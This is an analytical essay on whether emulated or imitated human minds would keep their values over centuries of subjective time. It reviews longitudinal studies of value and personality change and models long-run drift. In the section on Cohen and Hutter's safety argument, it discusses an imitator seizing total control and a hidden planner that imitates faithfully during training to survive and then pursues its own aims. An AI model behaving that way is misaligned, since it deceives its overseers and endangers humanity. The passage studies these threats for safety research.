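# Value drift in human minds over long stretches of subjective time and reflection

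## Human imitations, subjective time and the meaning of value drift

Value drift is any lasting change, good or bad, in what a mind cares about, measured from where that mind started. People's values drift over an ordinary adult life. The values of a *human imitation*, a system built to think or act as a particular human or a typical one would, might drift for much longer, because the imitation could run faster than a brain and need not die. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing great harm, would like to hand important work to such imitations, partly because we already know what humans are like. But nobody has lived for centuries, so we don't know whether a person's values would still be recognizably human after that much experience.

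### What the two kinds of imitation copy

A *brain emulation* is a working model of a specific person's brain, detailed enough to go on thinking as that person would. A *learned imitator* is a model trained on records of human behaviour to predict what a human would do or say next, rather than to copy the brain processes that produce that behaviour.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as matching a system's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, while a simulation need only match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It would convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and views. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would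 find the memory trace or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

Nobody is close to emulating a human. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole, and no one has yet recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal. In 2026, a new wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's central nervous system prompted a wave of online demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and stressed that nobody has uploaded a fly. The diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay.

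Learned imitators already exist in rough form. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes "digital twins", models that use a person's real answers to predict how that person would answer new questions, and states that every such twin loses something of the person by design. The loss can be large. In the personality questionnaires of *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), many models stayed near the population average instead of tracking the individual. The clearest exception was GPT-4, now an old model, and only on some traits. Commercial chatbots are even further from pure imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents, trained to earn reward with a penalty for straying too far from a base model that only predicts. A chatbot's behavior over a long run is therefore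 weak evidence of how a faithful imitator would behave.

The two kinds would also drift for different reasons. A good enough emulation reproduces whatever in the brain makes a person change with experience. A learned imitator learns only the human change shown in its records and must extrapolate the rest.

### A century in five weeks

*Subjective time* is the amount of experience a mind goes through, however much time passes outside it. If an emulation runs *s* times as fast as a human brain, *T* years of experience take *T/s* years outside. At 1,000 times human speed, a century of experience takes 36.5 days. At that speed, a copy of a forty-year-old would take a little over 29 days to pass the age of about 120, which the longest-lived humans have reached.

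To the emulation, the outside world would seem to have almost stopped, though the emulation need not feel hurried. A friend's one-second pause would last nearly 17 minutes, and a one-minute phone call would fill most of a waking day. Only other minds running at a similar speed could keep it company in real time.

Such speeds are a long way off for emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale brain simulation needs one to three petabytes of memory and about 10 exaFLOP/s, or ten billion billion arithmetic operations a second. If that is enough to run at ordinary human speed, a thousandfold speed-up would take roughly a thousand times as many operations a second. They consider memory and the links between chips tighter limits than arithmetic.

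Subjective time for a learned imitator can be measured by how long a person would have needed to live through the same events. The imitator has no brain whose speed could be used instead, and it may not experience anything. Cohen (2019), in *Just Imitate Humans?*, imagined a group of people in a house who type responses to what appears on a computer screen while a program learns to predict their keystrokes. A century of subjective time for that program is a sequence of screens and keystrokes that would have taken the group a century. Cohen also expected a good enough imitation to have memories of a childhood it never had.

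People want these systems largely for their speed. Cohen's two reasons for optimism were that imitations could run much faster than people and that there could be very many of them. Cohen asked whether enough of them could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* relies on the same hope, that better hardware will speed up a faithful simulation of a human researcher. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares an emulation with a person in a fictional room where time runs fast. The person suffers severe penalties for the extra time, and the essay argues that most of these would not apply to an emulation or that its operators could soften them.

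However, speeding up an imitation affects drift differently from running more copies. A hundred copies that each work for one year supply as much labour as one copy that works for a century, but none of them ages by more than a year, while the single copy becomes a kind of mind no one has encountered. An operator can choose the first arrangement by keeping a *snapshot*, a stored copy of the imitation's state, and by *resetting*, which means ending an instance after a set time and starting again from the snapshot. Some tasks are hard to divide this way. For example, people have suggested letting a copy of someone think about ethics for ten thousand years so that its thinking can build on itself.

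### The argument that imitations are safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, *AI Magazine*, November 2025) makes the best-known case for trusting learned imitations of humans. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to tell from a real one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

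Most of the paper responds to six arguments that an imitator might go wrong anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that very good prediction requires some part of the system to decide where to direct attention. That part has the goal of predicting accurately, and an agent can achieve most goals better if it first seizes control of everything. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever had effects inside the computation, so the simplest model it could form of its own actions would include only those effects and give it no reason to try to influence the outside world. Another argument, which they adapt from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, concerns a hidden planner that imitates humans faithfully during training in order to survive, then pursues its own aims afterwards. They reply that such a planner adds nothing to accuracy, so training would tend to remove it. They are less confident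 in this reply because it depends on how future systems are built.

Critics disputed the paper's premises in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objected that no human has taken total control because no human has been able to, so there is no data on what people would do if they could. Another participant answered that the appetite for wealth and power levels off, so someone with ten million dollars would run few risks to reach ten trillion. The first critic doubted this and would have been surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted such a fortune without the broad consent of others. Another critic pointed out that some people do want all or most of humanity gone, and that an imitator could be modeled on one of them.

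The objection about ability seems right, and it greatly weakens the first premise. It weakens the second less, since even the objector was fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want to cause extinction if they had the power. But the argument then depends almost entirely on what humans value rather than on what they have managed to do, so it is sensitive to anything that changes those values.

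The evidence for the second premise comes from people who lived at most about 120 years, nearly all of them far less, in ordinary surroundings, with a body, a job and neighbours who aged at the same rate. It shows what such people want, but the argument also depends on what an instance would want after five centuries at a speed that cuts it off from everyone outside. The six replies don't address this, since they all concern ways in which a system might fail to imitate. Cohen and Hutter describe the target of training as "indistinguishability from humans", but there is no five-hundred-year-old human to compare the instance with. Perfect copying would not help, because a perfect emulation would do exactly what its original would have done at that age, and nobody knows what that is.

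In 2019, commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* raised a related worry, that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances and that imitations would inherit the fault. Cohen's design had the program hand decisions back to real people when it was unsure what they would do. Beyond that, Cohen relied mostly on the intuition that if the people behind the data are well adjusted, strange experiences will not lead them to kill everyone. That is plausible for a week of strange experiences but much harder to judge for a century of them.

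Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) is more favorable to emulations than most, but still recognizes the problem of drift. Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. This excludes an emulation run 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane, which Wyeth says a competent scheme would avoid. Wyeth also thinks that, for some people, an emulation could at first serve its original's wishes almost perfectly, but suspects that this would weaken over time because, without countermeasures, the emulation "would tend to drift away" from its original.

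### Three ways to measure drift

Value drift is a lasting change in a person's aims. A donor who switches charities after learning that one of them wastes money has not drifted, because the donor has the same values and better information. A bad mood is not drift either, because it passes. People who worry about value drift often have different tests for it in mind.

One test, closeness to the starting values, measures how far the imitation's present values are from its values at the moment of copying, regardless of the direction of change. The baseline has to be the moment of copying because the original, if still alive, is changing too, and an instance that has stayed exactly the same will still differ from an original who has not. Psychologists who follow living people use two statistics for this kind of question. *Mean-level change* is how far a group's average on a trait or value moves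 as its members age. *Rank-order stability* is how well people keep their places relative to one another, expressed as a correlation between two measurements. One can change without the other. If everyone in a group becomes more cautious by the same amount, the mean moves but the rank-order correlation is still 1.

A second test is whether the values stay in the *human range*, the spread of values found among people who live or have lived. This test matters most for Cohen and Hutter, whose argument needs an imitation to resemble some person, but not necessarily its own younger self. The test is loose, because the range includes saints, torturers and the people the third critic had in mind.

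The third test is whether the change is an *endorsed change*, one that the starting person would accept if they understood how it came about. The test uses the starting person's judgment because a mind that has drifted will usually approve of its new values. The history matters because someone might accept a new conviction that came from years of argument but reject the same conviction if it came from isolation and exhaustion. A commenter on *What's your p(weird)?* thinks change in a mind's final values is almost certainly bad, except for someone who values the process of such change itself. That exception may cover many people, since plenty hope to grow wiser without knowing what they will think once they are wiser.

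Suppose that after two hundred subjective years, an emulation of a devoted nurse is indifferent to strangers and cares mainly about its own comfort. This change passes the test of human range, because many humans have been like that, but it fails the test of endorsement, because the original nurse would be appalled. If the emulation had instead come to care for every stranger as much as for its own child, the nurse might be delighted, though perhaps no human has ever been like that.

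Endorsement becomes less reliable over longer periods. The nurse at forty might approve of the person she would be at sixty, who would approve of the one at eighty, and so on for twenty steps. Yet the forty-year-old might recoil from the last person in the chain. *Reflection*, or deliberate thinking about what to value, can produce such chains because it includes revising the standards that guide that thinking. Over the same period, *psychological connectedness*, the direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times, may decline until almost no links remain between the first person and the last. It is then unclear why the first person's judgment should bind the last.

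## How much values and personality change within an adult life

The direct evidence on value drift in humans comes from people who answered the same questions about themselves years apart. The longest such records span 26 years for values and 63 years for personality. Adults keep changing well past the age when many theorists expected them to settle, though mostly slowly and in similar directions.

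### What the questionnaires measure

Most of this research on values uses a scheme devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It lists ten values, or broad goals, that according to his theory all people share but rank differently. Self-transcendence combines universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (care for those close to you). Its opposite, self-enhancement, combines achievement and power. Conservation combines security, conformity and tradition. Its opposite, openness to change, combines self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. Acting on a value tends to get in the way of its opposite, so the theory predicts that when one rises, the other falls.

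One of Schwartz's questionnaires lists 57 value terms, and respondents rate each from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Another describes fictional people and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Researchers often subtract each person's average rating from all of their answers, because the theory concerns how people prioritize values relative to one another. This adjustment can hide drift. If someone came to care a little less about everything, so that every rating fell by one point, their adjusted scores would not change.

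Personality traits are lasting patterns of thought, feeling and behavior. The usual list, the Big Five, is openness to experience, conscientiousness (being organized and reliable), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (being prone to worry and distress). Traits differ from values, since a conscientious person can work hard for a hospital or for a drug cartel. But psychologists have tracked traits in more people and for longer than they have tracked values, and traits affect how people act on their values.

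Studies of both kinds often report change in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. A rise of half a standard deviation would move an average person to about the 69th percentile of the original group.

### Telling age apart from generation and history

If 70-year-olds care more about tradition than 30-year-olds, they may have come to care more as they aged, or their parents may have raised them that way. Researchers call the first an age effect and the second a cohort effect, meaning an effect of when someone was born. Period effects come from events that affect everyone at once, such as a financial crisis.

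Following the same people over time shows whether individuals change, while a single survey can only compare people of different ages. The two methods can give opposite results. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) describes a three-year panel study in New Zealand in which older people rated conservation values higher than younger people did, yet individuals' ratings of those values fell during the study.

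Even a long panel study does not separate the effects of age from those of historical period, because everyone who aged from 30 to 40 between 2008 and 2018 also lived through the events of those ten years. No statistical method can fully separate the effects of age, period and birth cohort without an extra assumption. Age equals the survey year minus the birth year, so researchers can attribute a steady trend to different combinations of the three without changing how well the model fits.

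Two teams analyzed the same Dutch panel with different methods and disagreed about whether the values of older and younger adults differ because of age or generation. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, sorted people into four generations and concluded that the differences were mainly generational. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used ten narrower birth cohorts, let the rate of change vary with age, and attributed most of the same differences to age. Both teams attributed differences in hedonism to generation.

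This dispute matters for a human imitation mainly when someone tries to predict its drift. If people changed because they aged, a faithful emulation might change in the same way wherever it ran, but if they changed because of a recession or a war, an emulation that never heard of these events would not change that way.

### Which values rise and which fall

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one of which followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathizers from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. On a nine-point scale, their average rating of conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16. Self-transcendence rose by about 0.2 points and self-enhancement fell by the same amount. Openness to change fell during their thirties, then returned to its starting level.

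The activists are an unusual group, so the team also analyzed 7,833 people from a representative German panel, whose average age was 21 in 1990 and 45 in 2016. Conservation and self-transcendence rose here too, while self-enhancement and openness to change fell. The shifts ranged from about 0.3 standard deviations for self-transcendence to about 0.7 for openness, based on the spread among respondents in 1990. Only 22% of these people gave answers spanning the full 26 years, so the curves combine many shorter records.

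The German results also depend on which questions were used to measure each value. The representative panel did not use Schwartz's questions, so the team matched the panel's existing questions to his scheme. They measured conservation by the importance people placed on having children and a happy partnership, and openness by the importance they placed on travel and fulfilling their potential. People can be expected to value children more at 35 than at 21. But the activists' conservation scores also rose, and they answered questions about social order, politeness and tradition instead, which makes the result more convincing.

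The Dutch studies are more detailed. Leijen and colleagues kept only the 1,599 people who had answered all seven surveys between 2008 and 2020, about a quarter of those who answered the first one. They were aged 16 to 84 at the start. The youngest generation, who averaged 21, came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. Achievement, conformity and hedonism did not change within people in any generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who gave at least one usable set of answers, and stopped in 2019 to avoid the pandemic. They found that universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year at all ages, while stimulation and achievement fell by about 0.015 on average.

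Some of the remaining disagreements may come from how the teams assigned survey items to values. Both started from the same survey, but Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" towards self-direction and "wisdom" towards universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse. One study counted "a world of beauty" towards universalism and the other counted it towards stimulation. The teams therefore measured self-direction slightly differently, which may help explain why they disagreed about whether it rises in young adults.

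Most values change more slowly after about 40. In the representative German panel, most of the movement came between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties. In Leijen and colleagues' model of the Dutch panel, women without higher education in the youngest generation lost about 0.55 points on stimulation over twelve years. The loss was 0.30 points in the next generation, whose average age was 37 at the start, and 0.17 points in the one after that, whose average age was 54.

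Although change slows, it does not stop, and some values change direction. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that benevolence and conformity gained importance in younger adults and lost it in older ones, while the growth of universalism showed no sign of slowing. In the representative German panel, conservation was falling by the end about as fast as it had been rising at the beginning, although fitted curves are least reliable at their ends. That panel also stops at about age 50, so it provides little evidence about later life.

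### How much of the movement lasts

In both the Dutch and German data, about half of the variation in answers came from the same person answering differently at different times, rather than from differences between people. Differences in people's long-run trends accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in the Dutch data and about 3% to 10% in the German data. Much of the remaining variation within individuals probably reflects passing moods, temporary circumstances and careless answers, none of which count as value drift. Some of it could be lasting change that did not follow a steady trend, which these models would not identify.

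Rank-order stability supports the same reading. Leijen and colleagues found an average correlation of .44 between people's values in 2008 and in 2020, compared with .53 between 2008 and 2009. Few people can have transformed their values in a year, so the one-year correlation is probably low mainly because of noise and short-term fluctuation. Dividing .44 by .53 suggests that the twelve-year correlation would be around .8 without them. The youngest generation was less stable, with a raw twelve-year correlation of .34, though it contained only 106 people.

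Individuals' rankings of their own values were also fairly stable. The average correlation between a person's two rankings, twelve years apart, was .61. It was lowest in the youngest generation, at .48, and highest among the baby boomers, at .64. The oldest group's average was slightly below the boomers', but the difference was too small to be reliable. Leijen and colleagues suggest that nearness to death might make old people's priorities less stable, or that cognitive decline might make their answers less consistent. An emulation of an old person might inherit either problem.

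### Personality from 15 to 90

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, covering 166,971 people. They estimated a separate average for every year of age, so the curve could take any shape. They treated cohort and period effects as random variation around that curve, which is an assumption of the kind described above. A steady trend from one generation to the next could still look like an effect of age.

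They measured change in two ways. If *m(a)* is the average level of a trait at age *a*, then

net change = *m(90)* − *m(15)*

cumulative change = |*m(16)* − *m(15)*| + |*m(17)* − *m(16)*| + … + |*m(90)* − *m(89)*|

Net change is the difference between the start and end of the period. Cumulative change adds up the size of every yearly change, regardless of direction, so a rise and an equal fall add together instead of cancelling out. The table gives Wright and colleagues' results in standard deviations.

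| Trait | Net change, age 15 to 90 | Cumulative change |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 |

Conscientiousness therefore changed about four times as much in total as it did from start to finish. The gap is even clearer for churchgoing, with a net change of almost exactly zero and a cumulative change of 1.21. This matters to anyone who wants to stop an imitation partway through a long life, because the imitation could be further from its starting point in the middle than at the end.

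The cumulative figures probably overstate somewhat how much the average changes. Each yearly average contains some random error, and errors in either direction add to the total because it counts increases and decreases alike. But the figures may understate how much individuals change. If one person becomes more outgoing and another becomes less outgoing by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

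The panels contain few questions about values. The closest measure is how important religion is to people, which had the smallest cumulative change (0.97) of the 32 characteristics that Wright and colleagues compared on this scale. This suggests that deep commitments change less than habits and circumstances, but the evidence is weak because religion is only one commitment and all four countries are wealthy Western democracies.

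Researchers usually interpret the trait results as maturation, meaning that people become better suited to work, family and other social roles. This pattern may not be universal. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to twelve years and found small declines in all five traits, including conscientiousness and agreeableness. Calling a change "maturity" also means judging it from society's point of view. A 20-year-old who prizes adventure might not endorse becoming a 50-year-old who prizes good order, however well the older person fits in.

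It would help to know what causes these changes, since an emulation might have no new marriage, no children and no ageing body. Smallenbroek and colleagues think life events cause much of the change, and it seems plausible that careers and parenthood lead people to put more value on stability and on other people. However, Wright and colleagues note that life events have small and inconsistent average effects on traits, and Bleidorn et al. (2021) concluded in a review that researchers still know little about when, why and how traits change. So we can't assume that removing the usual events of adult life would keep a person's character fixed or make it drift faster.

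### The same people after 50 and 63 years

Nobody in the eight panels answered questions at both 15 and 90. The best evidence on how the same people change over most of a lifetime comes from *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019). It compares how 1,795 people described themselves on ten personality scales in a 1960 survey of American high-school students and again 50 years later.

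Personality at 16 weakly predicted personality at 66, with an average correlation of .23, or .31 after correcting for measurement error. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .31 means that when you pick two people at random, the one who scored higher at 16 will also score higher at 66 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The group also changed as a whole, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations per scale. The largest rise was in "mature personality", the survey's term for getting work done and accepting responsibility. On a typical scale, about 40% of people changed by more than measurement error could easily explain. Nearly everyone (98%) changed that much on at least one scale, but only 0.2% did on all ten.

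Damian and colleagues also tested whether people kept their own particular mix of traits. The average correlation between a person's profile at 16 and at 66 was .37, but pairing teenagers with random strangers in their sixties gave .25, because most people's profiles resemble the typical one. After subtracting the typical profile, the correlation was .17 for the same person at both ages and .01 for random pairs. Much of the apparent stability in people's profiles therefore comes from their resemblance to the typical profile at both ages. For a human imitation, staying within the human range could be considerably easier than staying recognizable as the person it imitates.

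The study has some weaknesses. The follow-up used shorter versions of most scales, and an apparent rise in sociability vanished when the team adjusted for this. Everyone was a teenager in 1960, so the study can't separate the effects of aging from those of living through the following half-century. It also starts at age 16, whereas a copy of a forty-year-old would start after the years of fastest change, so the drop from 16 to 66 is probably larger than the copy's would be over its first 50 years.

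*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covered an even longer period and found much less stability. Teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics, such as perseverance and self-confidence, when the children were about 14. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. No correlation between the ratings at 14 and those at 77 was both positive and statistically significant, and the highest was .12.

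More of the child's character may last into old age than these ratings show, because teachers rated the participants at 14 and the participants rated themselves at 77. Even at 77, participants' ratings of themselves correlated only .26 to .48 with ratings by people close to them. A teacher's rating at 14 could hardly match a self-rating at 77 much better than this, even if the person had not changed at all. The teachers also seem to have confused character with intelligence, since their ratings tracked the children's intelligence scores, and each characteristic was measured with only one question.

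When Harris and colleagues modelled the rating habits of each group of raters, estimated stability rose to .26 for steadiness of mood and .22 for conscientiousness, though these estimates have wide margins of error and depend on strong assumptions. They are close to the figures from Damian and colleagues, whose participants rated themselves both times. The American study by Damian and colleagues deserves more weight, and the Scottish study by Harris and colleagues gives little reason to think that a lifetime erases personality altogether.

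Stability depends on a person's age as well as on the length of the interval. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe a theory in which rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another, increases until about age 60. In *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), Bleidorn and colleagues combined the results of many longitudinal studies and found that rank-order stability rises in early life, with little sign of a further increase after about 25. If they are right, a forty-year-old's personality is no more stable than a twenty-five-year-old's, and starting from an older original would protect less against drift than one might hope.

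### Why people expect to stay the same

Someone who agrees to be copied will probably underestimate how much the copy will change. The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described this tendency in 2013 as the "end of history illusion". They asked people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade, or how much they expected them to change over the next. At every age, people reported a good deal of past change and predicted much less to come.

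This evidence is weaker than it first appears. People may fully expect to change but have no idea in which direction, so their best single guess about their future answers is their present ones. Memory may also be unreliable, because people may exaggerate how different they used to be, but Wright and colleagues note that the changes people perceive in themselves tend to agree with the changes researchers observe.

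Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents rated the Big Five among the most stable of 25 characteristics, changing less than self-esteem, health and income. In the panel data, however, the Big Five changed as much as many of the other characteristics. The survey asked about people in general, not about the respondents themselves. It also shows only that people underestimate personality change relative to other kinds of change, because ratings on an eleven-point scale cannot be converted into standard deviations.

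I would still expect most volunteers for copying to underestimate drift.

### What the scores leave out

A value questionnaire measures how a person ranks broad goals, but not how they apply them. Someone might give equality the same high rating at 30 and at 60 despite having changed their mind about whether it extends to animals, foreigners or the unborn. This person's values would appear stable in the panel data. Schwartz's scheme also doesn't describe everyone's priorities well. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite research in which the values of more than 30% of people across European countries did not fit its circular pattern.

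Specific traits and values may change more than broad ones. Bleidorn and colleagues' analysis of personality studies found that measures of narrow traits were less stable than measures of the broad traits that contain them, though some of this difference may arise because narrow measures tend to be noisier. If values behave similarly, the panels understate how much people's particular moral views change.

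The gap between people's value scores and their answers to specific moral questions is widest for questions that nobody has yet had to answer. An emulation might have to decide whether ending one of its own copies is a killing, or how much it owes to people who live a thousand times more slowly. Two people with identical scores for universalism could give opposite answers, and one person could reverse their answers after a century of thought while their score stayed the same.

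## Extending the curves of adult change beyond the human lifespan

Any estimate of what an imitation would care about after 500 years of subjective time comes from extending a curve beyond the data, because studies have followed people for at most one human lifetime. Curves that match over an ordinary lifetime can give completely different predictions for the centuries after it.

### Why a straight line fails

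The simplest extension assumes that average change continues at the same pace. At the pace Wright and colleagues found for conscientiousness, 0.48 standard deviations in 75 years, 500 years would add

500 × 0.48 / 75 = 3.2 standard deviations.

The average 500-year-old would then be more conscientious than 99.9% of the original population. The data do not support this prediction, because conscientiousness did not rise steadily over those 75 years and the slope depends on which years and sample one picks. Schimmack (2019) analyzed four waves of the German panel from 2005 to 2017 and found no steady trend in any of the Big Five. Conscientiousness ended lower than it began, so a straight line through those data would slope down.

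The slope may not reflect ageing. *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a post on Replication Index, the blog where Schimmack publishes reanalyses, notes that young, middle-aged and old Germans all shifted by nearly the same amount between 2005 and 2013. It concludes that historical change caused the shift, since ageing should affect different ages differently. That goes too far, because if people matured at a steady pace throughout life, all age groups would also shift equally. Still, a trend that might come from history is a poor basis for predicting how an emulation would change.

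Even a real effect of age would probably level off. If people become more organized because they take on jobs and children, the change should slow once they have adapted. It is harder to determine how far individuals stray from any trend they share.

### A random walk, a pull to the average and a permanent core

Let *x(t)* be a person's score on one trait or value after *t* years, in standard deviations from the population average. In a random walk, each year adds an independent random step *e(t)*:

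*x(t + 1)* = *x(t)* + *e(t)*

If the yearly steps have a standard deviation of *σ*, the spread of possible positions after *t* years is *σ*√*t*. It grows with the square root of time because many steps cancel out. Steps of 0.2, about the size the retest studies below suggest, give a spread of 1.4 after 50 years and 4.5 after 500, so a mind that drifts like this eventually leaves the human range.

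Questionnaire scores do not seem to follow a random walk for long. If they did, a group with a spread of 1 at age 20 would have a spread of 1.7 at age 70, and ordinary surveys would almost certainly detect the increase. But a questionnaire has a highest and a lowest possible answer, so it cannot show that someone has moved beyond either limit. It also does not measure particular moral views, which could follow their own random walk.

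Another model adds a pull towards the population average. Each year the person keeps a fraction *p* of their distance from it:

*x(t + 1)* = *p* × *x(t)* + *e(t)*

The correlation between the starting score and the score *t* years later is then *r(t)* = *p^t*, which falls towards zero. The spread of scores stays constant, so the mind keeps changing but stays within the human range. Eventually, its score typically differs from the original by about 1.4 standard deviations, as much as the scores of two strangers differ.

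The last model gives each person a permanent core, which accounts for a share *s* of the differences between people, plus a changing part that behaves as in the previous model:

*r(t)* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p^t*

The correlation never falls below *s*, because each person varies around their own set point rather than a common average. If *s* is 0.5, the typical distance from the start never exceeds about 1 standard deviation, so the imitation stays fairly near its original for as long as it runs.

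The choice of model matters a great deal to anyone who copies an unusually good person. Suppose the original's concern for strangers is 2 standard deviations above average. The table gives the copy's expected position, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Model | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, steps of 0.2 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 4.5 |
| Pull to the average, *p* = 0.9877 | 1.1 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 1.0 |
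| Permanent core, *s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.95 | 1.1 ± 0.8 | 1.0 ± 0.9 |

Carefully selecting a kind original makes the mind unusually kind for only a few decades if its traits are pulled toward the average and it has no stable core. If it does have one, about half of the advantage lasts.

Even a mind that stays within the human range could become dangerous over a long run. If *p* is 0.98, the correlation between a mind and its earlier self falls to .36 in 50 years, so over 500 years the mind resembles a series of about ten loosely related people. Suppose one person in a hundred has values that would make them dangerous with great power. The chance that at least one of ten people has such values is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The true figure would be higher, because the mind could also pass through a dangerous period between those ten points. A long run therefore weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument,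 because it gives an imitation more chances to resemble an unusual human.

### Two curves that meet at 50 years

The settings in the table make the last two models almost indistinguishable after 50 years. They differ both before and after that.

| Years | Permanent core (*s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.95) | No core (*p* = 0.9877) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
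| 500 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

A psychologist with only the 50-year correlation could not tell whether the 500-year correlation should be 0.5 or nearly zero. Ten-year data help, because in a model with a stable core most of the decline happens early, whereas without a core the correlation falls by the same fraction every year.

Measurement error makes it harder to tell whether there is a core. Suppose there is none, but random error lowers every correlation by a tenth. The observed 10-year correlation is then .80 instead of .88, the same value the core model predicts for a perfect questionnaire. Researchers can cancel the error by dividing the 20-year correlation by the 10-year one, but the resulting ratios, .85 with a core and .88 without, are so close that only a very large study could tell them apart. To separate the models, researchers need to survey the same people several times, at both short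 and long intervals.

### The evidence for a permanent core

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) compiled 3,217 retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. The table lists its estimates by interval, as quoted by the blog Replication Index (2021), along with the blog's own correction for measurement error.

| Years between tests | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
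|---|---|---|
| 1 | .55 | .98 |
| 5 | .52 | .90 |
| 10 | .49 | .82 |
| 20 | .41 | .67 |
| 40 | .25 | .45 |

The correction uses a rule the sociologist David Heise worked out in 1969. If change accumulates and nobody has a permanent core, the correlation between the first and third tests equals the correlation between the first and second times the correlation between the second and third. Two correlations of .8 should give .64. Random error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, so the observed correlation between the first and third tests is higher than the product of the other two, and the size of the gap can be used to estimate the error.

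The corrected column is 0.98 raised to the number of years, so extending it gives .13 after 100 years and .02 after 200. These figures are not evidence against a core, because the correction assumes there is none. The observed column doesn't show whether there is a core either. It falls by .006 to .008 a year throughout, as if the estimates came from a fitted straight line, which would reach zero after about 70 years and then turn negative.

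Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, reorganized the same collection of studies by the exact ages at each test. They argued that the size of a single correlation reveals little about what lasts. One well-known set of adult correlations averages about .65, and a curve that falls to zero fit it as well as one that levels off near .55.

For neuroticism, they found signs that the correlation between early and later scores levels off. Scores at age 1 correlated .13 with scores at age 5, .14 at 6, .12 at 15 and .18 at 20. They built a model in which chance events, a person's influence on their own surroundings, and an unchanging factor all shape a trait. Removing the unchanging factor raised the model's typical error from .19 to .25. This gives limited support for an unchanging core, since their table stops at age 30 and has many empty cells.

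The unchanging factor may also grow more important with time. In one of Fraley and Roberts's simulations, the correlation with later scores levelled off at about .25 for scores at age 1 and about .47 for scores at age 10, because by age 10 people had spent longer moving towards their set points. By the same reasoning, a copy of a forty-year-old would start closer to its set point than a copy of a teenager.

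Anusic and Schimmack (2016) gave the highest estimate in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, attributing 83% of the reliable differences in personality to stable influences, but only about half of those in self-esteem and life satisfaction. In their model, the changing part of personality fades so quickly that correlations soon reach their minimum and fall no further over longer intervals.

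In a later post on Replication Index, Schimmack analyzed an American panel that measured people three times, about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the two ten-year correlations were .78 and .80, and the twenty-year correlation was .72. For openness, the correlation fell from .80 and .84 over ten years to .75 over twenty. The drop was smaller for the other three traits. Schimmack concludes that the 2016 model overstates the stable core of personality, but three waves were too few to tell whether the core is smaller or doesn't exist.

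Four waves of the German panel allowed a better test. Schimmack estimated that 64% to 74% of the variation in each trait did not change over the 12 years they covered, while the rest kept about 65% to 79% of its position from one year to the next. The stable portion may still change over longer periods.

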